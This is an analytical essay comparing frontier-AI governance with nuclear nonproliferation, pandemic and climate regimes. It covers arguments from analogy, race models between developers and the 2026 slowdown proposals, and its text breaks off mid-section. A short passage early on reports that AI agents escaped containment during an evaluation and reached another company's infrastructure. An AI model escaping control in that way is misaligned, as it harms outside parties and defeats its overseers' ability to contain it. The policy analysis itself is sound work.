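# AI governance compared with nuclear nonproliferation, pandemics and climate change

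## The three comparisons and how an analogy can support a policy

Politicians, AI developers and scholars often compare the risks of advanced artificial intelligence with three older global dangers: the spread of nuclear weapons, pandemic disease and climate change. Each has its own regime, meaning the treaties, organisations, rules and habits by which states govern it. People who draw the comparisons hope to learn from these regimes how to govern AI, but how much of the experience carries over is disputed.

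Two texts from May 2023 made the comparisons familiar. One was a single-sentence statement, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement does not mention climate change, though climate scientists were among the signatories.

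Eight days earlier Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI, had gone further and named an institution. Their *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that efforts to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human beings, would eventually need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency). Any project above a set threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely systems were deployed. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits, and the authority would leave questions such as what an AI may say to national governments.

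By 2026 such proposals had reached the United Nations. In September AFP published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A day later Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, wrote in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had already governed the risks of nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and should do the same for AI. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. In November Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported from a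 summit in Barbados.

### Frontier AI and its dangers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose failures or misuse could do large-scale harm. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists the main dangers as loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Accidents also belong on the list.

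Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm and finds the model helpful, whereas an accident requires only a mistake. In 2026 Anthropic reported that systems under evaluation had reached the computers of outside organisations after a configuration error gave them internet access. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside the limits people set and people cannot reliably stop them. During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI called this one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of a path to losing control. Both incidents happened in testing, before the systems reached customers.

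Widespread social harm has no single moment of failure. The opinion piece in IPS Journal lists discrimination by algorithms, unequal access to computing power and damage to human relationships, and criticizes the Security Council for overlooking such effects when it discussed AI in autumn 2026. Slow social damage from ordinary commerce looks more like climate change, while misuse by a hostile group looks like the spread of weapons and an escaped agent looks like a laboratory leak.

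### The three older dangers

A nuclear war would kill by blast, fire and radiation, and afterwards by hunger. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reported that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health expects the famine to reach every region of the world, and that it counted 22 nuclear-weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. The danger comes from states, since no private group has ever built a bomb. The main treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons, and in return promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. The IAEA, founded in 1957, applies safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material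 to weapons. Its head, Rafael Grossi, still calls the treaty the cornerstone of the regime, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

Pandemics have killed on the scale of world wars. *Planet in Peril* (Bess 2022) puts the death toll of the 1918–20 influenza at 50 million. Most pandemics begin naturally, when an animal pathogen passes to people, but a laboratory accident or a deliberate release could also start one. Human decisions then determine how far the disease spreads. The main international body for dealing with pandemics is the World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948. Its International Health Regulations (2005) require nearly every state to maintain systems for detecting outbreaks and to notify the WHO of events that may threaten other countries. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement,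 which covers prevention and access to vaccines and treatments.

Climate change happens as greenhouse gases from fossil fuels, farming and cleared forests accumulate and trap heat. The resulting heat, drought and rising seas harm people far from the source, decades after the emission. Almost everybody contributes through activities that are useful in themselves. Bess notes that world energy use grew as much between 2000 and 2010 as it had in the fifty years from 1910. A 1992 UN convention, whose members meet every year, provides the framework for international action. The Paris Agreement of 2015, made under that convention, uses a design known as pledge and review, in which each state sets its own target and reports on it publicly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, assesses the research for governments but makes no rules.

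### What a comparison claims

People who put AI beside one of these dangers may be making any of three claims, and the claims need different evidence.

The claim that AI is as serious as nuclear war is about the size and likelihood of the harm. The 2023 statement makes only this kind of claim. Its preamble gave the modest aim of opening up discussion and making severe risks easier to voice, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. Even on severity, AI does not compare in the same way with all three risks. Bess ranks harms on five levels, from the destruction of a city to the destruction of all life. He expects AI and synthetic biology to stop at the fourth level, human extinction, and thinks that nuclear war or severe climate change could reach the fifth. The Lancet Commission examined 17 threats and found that two, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI,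 could cause extinction this century. An accompanying editorial in *The Lancet* called the likelihood of both low. The commission thus ranks AI with nuclear weapons, above pandemics and climate change.

The claim that "AI is structured like nuclear weapons" is about who acts, what they need, how the danger spreads and who could stop it, not how serious the danger is. A computer virus, for example, can spread much as influenza does without killing anyone. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences but expressly not in its physics, and says the key difference is how fast the two spread. Fission requires rare materials and complex plants, but once a developer releases an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can copy them at little cost and run the model.

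The third claim is that an institution built for the older danger, or one like it, should govern AI. OpenAI's leaders made this claim in 2023 and gave a small part of the structural argument it needs by suggesting that tracking computing power and energy use could make inspection workable. In the later *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wants minimal additional regulation for AI at about today's level and reserves more inventive measures for superintelligence. The company therefore treats the nuclear comparison as apt for superintelligence but not for AI at about today's level.

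A causal link between AI and another danger is different from an analogy between them. AI could help somebody design a pathogen, or a state could let AI control nuclear weapons; the Lancet Commission lists both. A government could reasonably tighten laboratory security because of the first risk even if it believed that AI was nothing like a pandemic, and the International Health Regulations would cover an engineered outbreak whether its maker used a language model or a textbook. The peace researcher Sophia Hatz (2025) follows this distinction in her survey, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which leaves out work that only argues for extending existing agreements to cover AI-enabled weapons.

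### The form of the argument

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, called the source, with a new case, called the target. In the simplest version, the two share some known features, the source has a further feature, and so the target probably has that feature or a similar one. The conclusion does not follow with certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* explains, and its support can range from strong to negligible.

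John Maynard Keynes introduced the standard terms in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, the negative analogy of the known differences, and the neutral analogy of those features of the source whose counterpart in the target nobody has yet established. The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such comparisons in two columns, one for each case. The nuclear comparison fits her layout:

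| | Nuclear weapons (source) | Frontier AI (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | The technology has peaceful and harmful uses | The technology has peaceful and harmful uses |
| Negative analogy | Each new bomb needs its own fissile material | A trained model costs almost nothing to copy |
| Neutral analogy | Inspectors can often detect that a state has diverted material | Whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run |

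Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in such a table. Horizontal relations link an item in one column to its counterpart in the other, while vertical relations, especially cause and effect, link items within a column. A long list of horizontal similarities can be worthless without a vertical relation. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets may support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were real, but Reid had not shown that the shared features produce life. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann saw that a compound chemically similar to morphine made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously observed only with morphine. He correctly guessed that the compound would also relieve pain. His argument was better than Reid's because he had reason to think that the shared structure and effect had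 something to do with pain relief.

Much writing on AI and nuclear weapons resembles Reid's argument. Both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, matter to great powers, and have military and civilian uses, but none of these similarities explains why inspections of uranium plants succeed. The opposite mistake is to reject an analogy because the objects look different. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a case in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. Computer chips can therefore be analogous to uranium without resembling it, if controlling chips would restrain AI developers in the way that controlling uranium restrains bomb-makers.

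For a policy, then, the argument takes four steps:

1. Regime R worked because of feature F.
2. AI has feature F.
3. No other feature of AI defeats R.
4. So something like R would work for AI.

The first step is to claim that a feature of the source case explains why the policy worked there (a vertical relation). The second is to show that the target case shares this feature (part of the positive analogy), and the third is to check the differences between the cases (the negative analogy) for any that undermine the inference. On one account, IAEA safeguards worked because every nuclear bomb requires fissile material that is scarce, hard to make and measurable. Advanced chips are arguably the counterpart for frontier AI, which gives the second step some support. The third step is more difficult because model weights are easy to copy, which is the obvious difference that could defeat the analogy.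 Critics also object at this step that AI is a general-purpose technology.

The first step is often the weakest, though critics usually attack the second and third. It contains two claims, that the regime worked and that F was the reason. Anadolu Agency reported that in September 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's members his inspectors had verified nothing on the ground in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant. This setback does not refute the first step, because a regime can fail in one country and succeed in most others, but anyone who claims the regime worked needs to state how they measure success. The choice of F is just as open to dispute. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. If they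 are right, the condition to look for in AI is a shared interest between the US and China, which even a perfect system for counting chips would not create.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds even when all three premises hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "plausible". A plausible proposal may have a fair probability of success, or it may only have passed a first screening and merit further work. The historical comparisons with AI mostly show only that a proposal merits further work.

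### What scholars have drawn from the comparisons

Many comparisons are implied rather than argued for. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a weapon, electricity and a pollutant. He sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, or what side effects it has, and traces their influence from the first investment in a technology to court judgments. He points out that a person who suggests an "IAEA for AI" or an "IPCC for AI" also implies that AI resembles nuclear material or the climate, which affects what listeners think is feasible.

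The effect has limits. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing than those who read of it as a "virus". A majority of the second group still gave law-and-order answers, though a smaller one. Maas also argues that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for metaphors, but somebody who goes through the four steps commits to claims about history and technology that can be false. Research on AI metaphors has since grown quickly, with dozens of papers by late 2025, according to Making Science Public (2025).

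Hatz examined only the nuclear comparison, in more depth. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions, but excluded those that treated a nuclear case too superficially or made no recommendations. This left 43 works in four problem areas.

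Some writers who compare AI with nuclear technology study the first years of the atomic age, when physicists knew that a bomb might be possible and argued about secrecy and control. Others write about security strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other from seeking dominance because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. A third group writes about international institutions and agreements, and the IAEA is the model they most often propose and most often criticise. The newest group writes about domestic safety rules, drawing on the licensing of nuclear power stations, nuclear liability law and accident reporting. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

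Her main finding is that writers get more from the nuclear comparison than templates to copy. They borrow its vocabulary of deterrence and stability, which they use to state exactly where AI differs from the nuclear case. They draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They also use the history to support bold options, since a proposal to hand all dangerous AI work to an international body is harder to dismiss as naive when serious people once proposed the same for nuclear work.

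Hatz argues that these uses survive the standard objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. She is persuasive about vocabulary and bold options, because neither depends on a prediction. Some warnings do rest on a difference, as she says, such as the warning that the IAEA's methods would struggle with AI because software is intangible. But the warning that a plan that locks in one country's lead will fail, as in 1946, depends on a similarity, because the rivalry that sank the earlier plan must also be present in the new case. That warning has to pass the same steps as any hopeful argument. Her selection of works also calls for some caution, because a search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will miss most authors who think there are none to draw, and a search in English will miss much of what Chinese and Russian scholars have written about a regime that their governments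 helped to run.

The studies themselves acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that there is no history without the NPT to compare with ours. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. The reason may be the treaty, the alliances that protected countries without a bomb, the expense, or luck. Among the writers Hatz reviews, Ord points to the missing counterfactual, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn of a sample of one and of biases in the historical record. These problems weaken the first of the four steps, and closer study of AI cannot fix them.

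Comparing AI with several dangers at once is a partial remedy. *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (Baum, de Neufville and colleagues, 2022) draws on biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids, and compares each with a different feature of AI. Biotechnology shows how disputes over risky but useful research unfold. The first race to build nuclear weapons suggests what a race for AI could look like. In the case of global warming, the fossil fuel industry played down a danger from which it profited, and AI companies might do the same. Asteroids are the encouraging case, because policymakers learned to take seriously a risk that people had once laughed at.

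The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the authors' institute, draws four general lessons in its summary. Extreme severity may not be enough to make anybody act. Incentives and cultural outlook shape how people perceive a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. Success often depends on winning the support of those who stand to lose from the remedy. Wider social and political conditions shape both the risks and the efforts against them. A pattern that recurs across such different dangers is less likely to be an accident of Cold War history. But the lessons are too general to help a government choose between inspectors, subsidies and public pledges as ways to win over those who stand to lose. That choice depends on what each participant gains by cooperating and could gain by cheating.

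## What kind of cooperation problem AI poses

The benefit a country or company gets from cooperating depends on how everyone's efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett used this idea to classify global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). *Collective action on artificial intelligence* (2021), by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum of GCRI, reviews research on AI as a collective action problem.

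In an aggregate-effort problem, the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Climate change is the usual example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. Smallpox had to disappear from every country, because an outbreak remaining in one could have spread back to the rest. In a single-best-effort problem, only the largest contribution counts. If one country deflects an asteroid, every other country is safe.

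Mutual restraint concerns things that states agree not to do. Nuclear nonproliferation is an example, because a state that forgoes the bomb gives up a possible advantage and wants its rivals to do the same. It is also a weakest-link problem, since one exporter willing to sell enrichment equipment can undermine it, however careful the others are. Disease control also involves more than one kind of problem. Eradication depends on the weakest link, while a single laboratory can discover a vaccine for everyone, and slowing an epidemic that has already spread is closer to an aggregate-effort problem.

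### The same costs, two different problems

Suppose that ten countries can each make a cut in emissions that costs the country 4 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, itself included. Whatever the others do, a country that cuts is 3 worse off, because it pays 4 and gets back only 1. If the other nine cut, for example, it gets 9 by staying out and 6 by joining. All ten therefore stay out and get nothing, although each would have had 6 if all had cut. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

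Some of the countries can still gain by cutting together. If five commit to this, each receives a benefit of 5 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 1, while the five outsiders each receive 5 and give up nothing. A group of four would only break even. An agreement can therefore benefit its members and still leave them worse off than the countries outside it.

Now suppose the cost of 4 pays for a vaccination campaign instead. If all ten countries complete theirs, the disease disappears, which is worth 10 to each; if even one fails, nobody gains anything. A country that sees the other nine vaccinate gets 6 by joining them and nothing by staying out, so it has no reason to free-ride. It might still hold back if it doubts that the others will finish, because it would then waste its 4. This is an assurance game, in which cooperation is stable once everyone expects it. If one country cannot afford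 its campaign, the other nine have good reason to pay for it.

### A race between two developers

AI developers face a temptation that the vaccinating countries do not, because a developer that takes less care may win a prize. Suppose two developers each choose between caution and racing. If both are cautious, each gets 5. If one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race they split the prize again and get 5 each. But if anyone races, disaster strikes with probability *p* and costs each of them 50, so racing takes an average of 50*p* from both. The average payoffs for a small and a larger risk are:

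| | Risk of disaster 5% (*p* = 0.05) | Risk of disaster 20% (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races | 7.5 for the racer, −2.5 for the other | 0 for the racer, −10 for the other |
| Both race | 2.5 each | −5 each |

If its rival races, a developer does better by racing too, because a cautious developer still bears the risk and also loses the prize. If the rival is cautious, racing yields 10 − 50*p* and caution yields 5, so racing is better only when *p* is below 0.1. In that case racing is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *p* is above 0.1, neither developer gains by racing if the other is cautious, and the game is an assurance game. Mutual racing is still stable, so two developers who both fear the disaster may race because each expects the other to.

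A developer in the assurance game therefore needs some confidence in its rival. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the rival being cautious. Caution is the better choice when *p* × *q* is greater than 0.1. With a 20% risk of disaster, a developer should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same. With a 12% risk, it needs to be more than 83% sure. The greater the risk a developer sees, the less trust it needs in its rival, but below a 10% risk no amount of trust is enough.

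The developers may also disagree about *p*, on which experts differ widely. If one puts it at 20% and the other at 5%, the sceptic will race. The worried developer, knowing this, does best to race as well, so one confident sceptic is enough to prevent cooperation.

Mutual caution can also be worth more to one side than to the other. Suppose it preserves the current ranking, so that the leader gets 8 and the laggard 2. The leader then accepts mutual caution once the risk exceeds 4%, but the laggard accepts it only once the risk exceeds 16%. A leader who sincerely calls for a slowdown may therefore still be asking more of its rivals than of itself.

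### What the game leaves out

The payoffs cover only the two developers, although a disaster would also harm people who have no say in the race. If those people's losses were counted, racing could do the world more harm than good even at a risk well below 10%. The payoffs also leave out what the public would gain from getting useful AI sooner, which would favor racing. The game allows only one decision and two speeds, and it leaves out penalties, which could make racing unattractive at any level of risk.

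In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe allows more than two speeds. He models a race between great powers as a war of attrition, in which each side keeps raising the risk until one gives up. In the standard version with two rational players, each is prepared to lose about a third of the prize's value. If leaders thought winning the race would be as good as nuclear war would be bad, they would accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war.

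Dafoe expects real races to be worse. Players who don't understand the game may keep bidding long after they should have stopped. Decision makers may be overconfident or care about winning for its own sake. If competitors can't observe how much risk the other side is taking, or if judging the danger depends on disputed theory, each side may also come to believe it is the careful one and take more risks in response to the other's supposed recklessness.

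Dafoe also notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may keep rewarding each further advance. Once a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, which is why China kept fewer than 300 for nearly six decades. Nuclear powers therefore reached a point where they could safely stop racing, but with AI the temptation to race might return after every advance.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

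*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, shows that research to make an unsafe technology safer can increase the danger of a race to develop it.

In their model, two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology successfully. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise by one level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. The stronger version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. The winner's payoff is 0, and a disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. The loser's payoff is between −1 and 0, and the amount by which it falls below 0 is called enmity, because it measures how much each side minds the other's victory.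 Both states would therefore rather lose than suffer the disaster.

In one worked case enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state leads at level 2 while its rival is at level 1. Using the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster at each attempt. What the states do depends on the risk of the most powerful version:

- Above about 20%, both wait, and if the laggard catches up they deploy only the weaker version.
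- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but the states would deploy their most powerful versions if they drew level.
- Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions at once.

Now suppose that researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%. Each attempt at full power becomes safer, but the states now make attempts they would have avoided before. With the paper's parameters, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It stops once both states are deploying their most powerful versions, because they cannot become any less cautious, so every further safety improvement lowers the risk.

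Safety research is therefore more likely to help when rivals are bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway, than when fear still holds them back. Reducing enmity, unlike safety research, never raises the risk in this model.

Another surprising result of the model is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, if enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning. A laggard in that position gambles, and the leader may gamble too to finish first. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is hopelessly behind, it waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. Dafoe's chapter lists Boeing's 737 MAX and Uber's self-driving cars as cases in which commercial pressure led to fatal risks. Uber was trying to catch up at the time, and so was Boeing, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*,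 which says that pressure from Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

These results come from a model, and nobody has tested them against a set of real races. The exact thresholds depend on the chosen numbers, and the calculations assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour available to them. The general results still hold when the model has more than two competitors, when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. The authors warn against using the model to decide which great power to help or hinder, and suggest that institutions that build trust may do more good. For AI, the results support the lesson that a developer that finds a better safeguard should expect competitors, and its own managers, to use part of the safety gain to move faster. They do not support the broader claim that safety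 research is dangerous.

### Different AI dangers, different types

No single type of cooperation problem fits AI as a whole. Loss of control is close to a weakest-link problem. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face affected a company that had no part in their evaluation, and greater care at the other laboratories would not have prevented this. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants binding law for much the same reason, since a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

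The comparison with smallpox eradication is imperfect in two ways. First, a country gains nothing by keeping smallpox, whereas a careless developer may gain a market or a military lead. Loss of control is therefore a weakest-link problem in which developers are also tempted to race. Money and technical help can be enough for a poor country's vaccination campaign, but they will not be enough to make a developer that wants to win more careful. Second, good defences can make up for some carelessness elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

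An agreement on AI may need to cover only a handful of companies rather than every country, because only a developer with sufficiently capable models can cause a large-scale loss of control. *America First*, a newsletter essay that calls itself speculative, suggests that restraint by American laboratories alone might slow the whole frontier, if foreign laboratories depend on what American models have already publicly demonstrated. It proposes measuring how much each foreign release depends on those demonstrations. Until someone does, it is unclear whether foreign laboratories would slow down too or overtake the American ones.

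Misuse also follows the weakest-link pattern, since a terrorist needs only one model that will help, even if all the others refuse. Widespread social harm, such as discrimination by algorithms, is closer to aggregate effort because it depends on how many people and firms use AI and how they use it. No single company decides the outcome, but every improvement helps a little, as with cuts in emissions. An agreement that covers half the market would therefore achieve roughly half as much against this kind of harm as a complete one, though it might achieve very little against loss of control.

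Safety research can be a single best effort, because one laboratory's method for controlling AI systems could serve every laboratory once it is public. But the laboratories still have to adopt it, which is a weakest-link problem, and they may respond by racing harder, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues. Military competition between states is a problem of mutual restraint, in which each side gives up an advantage and has to know that the other has done the same.

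### The calls of 2026 to slow down

In 2026 several developers said what they would do if their rivals held back. Anthropic, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is almost exactly how a player in an assurance game would respond. The statement proves little by itself, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would hold back if they did. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of its intentions.

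In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In the game's terms, his estimate of *p* had risen, and so had the value of mutual caution, since researchers could now make good use of the extra time.

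His plan has three steps, and they differ in how far they depend on other people:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, with attention to whether anyone is cheating.

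Admitting evaluators takes away little of a company's lead and raises its rivals' confidence (*q* in the game), so a company can reasonably start there without waiting for anyone. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to take evaluators too. His matching pledge is what one would hope to see in an assurance game, but it matched the least demanding step, and a company can admit evaluators without slowing down at all. Elon Musk, who also endorsed the call, said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the first of Amodei's concerns, since a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

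Those who refused saw a different game. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", a remark about the prize that leaves out the shared disaster. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The terms on offer give some basis for that suspicion. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These terms offer China the laggard's payoff of 2 rather than an equal 5, so China would have to believe in a larger risk than the US would before accepting. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes one way to improve such an offer, in which the laggard gives up one kind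 of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as in the NPT.

Critics made a similar point about Anthropic's position among companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the attack on the race to the bottom but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He also asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A leader's interest in a slowdown means that rivals need better evidence than the leader's word, though it does not make the danger less real.

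Evidence that involved more sacrifice came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier it would not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* contrasted the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. An assurance game predicts roughly this difference, since a company that cannot rely on its rivals will do less alone than under a common rule. The difference also fits a company that wants credit for caution while giving up little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks the developers should stop. Amodei conceded that the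 delay was small in a race where a few months usually separate the American laboratories.

Amodei also gives a reason why a company might be cautious before its rivals are. In what he calls a race to the top, safer practices attract good staff, and competitors copy the practices to avoid losing recruits. If this advantage were worth 2 points in the game above, mutual caution would become stable at a 6% risk instead of 10%. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic draws its competitors into both the safety race and the capabilities race while its safety standard remains far too low. Who is right depends on whether good practices spread faster than capabilities, which neither has measured.

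Amodei wants a law to set the common rule for frontier companies, whereas the OpenAI plan that Altman and Greg Brockman published the same day relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role, according to Diario TI. Such an agreement can work in an assurance game, where nobody wants to be the first to break it, but companies will need something stronger if even one important developer thinks the risk is below the threshold. Companies also face a legal obstacle that states do not, because rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American competition law may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation on safety. Amodei has asked for limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

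## A general-purpose technology owned by companies

The developers who would have to slow down are private companies, and people use their products for almost everything. The most common objection to the nuclear comparison starts from this fact. Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that states built for themselves, while AI is a general-purpose technology that companies build and most of the economy can use, like electricity. They conclude that rules designed for nuclear weapons would fail or do harm if applied to AI.

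### The objection, premise by premise

Kahn and Horowitz argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI differs from nuclear technology in scope, excludability and strategic value. On scope, they say the bomb is by far the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI can go into almost any product or service, and they expect its most common uses to be commercial applications or military ones other than weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions.

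Excludability is how easily someone can keep others from getting something. Kahn and Horowitz describe the nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel for plutonium and enriched uranium. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. They think AI has no such input, though advanced chips come closest, and trained models are easy to copy.

Acquiring even one crude bomb greatly changes a state's strategic position, whereas AI adds to a country's power gradually. A regime for AI would therefore have no single threshold to guard. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence might create one by giving its first owner a lasting lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

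Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that governments have no monopoly on the chips, staff and knowledge that AI requires. Firms built 51 of the notable machine-learning models of 2023, while governments built two. They also see a clear line between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. AI has no such line, since a system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

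In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) stress that inspectors can detect tiny traces of nuclear material, whereas AI is software that companies increasingly design for mass use. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argues that states act together only once they agree that a danger is credible, and that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world.

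These premises support different conclusions. Easy copying is a reason to expect controls to fail, while broad use is a reason to expect them to do harm even where they work, because they would keep useful products from people. Private ownership supports neither conclusion by itself, but it affects whom a government has to regulate and who knows enough to write the rules.

The critics also want rules for AI. Kahn and Horowitz point out that authorities already oversee most fields in which companies might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and they would build on that oversight. Afina and Lewis, like Kahn and Horowitz, recommend the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. Drug companies need that agency's approval before they can sell a new drug, so a similar approval requirement for AI would restrict developers more than any federal law does now.

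### A line that states had to negotiate

Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disputes that the line is a hard one. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she writes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreement over where the line ran, and that states settled the question through political, legal and technical negotiation.

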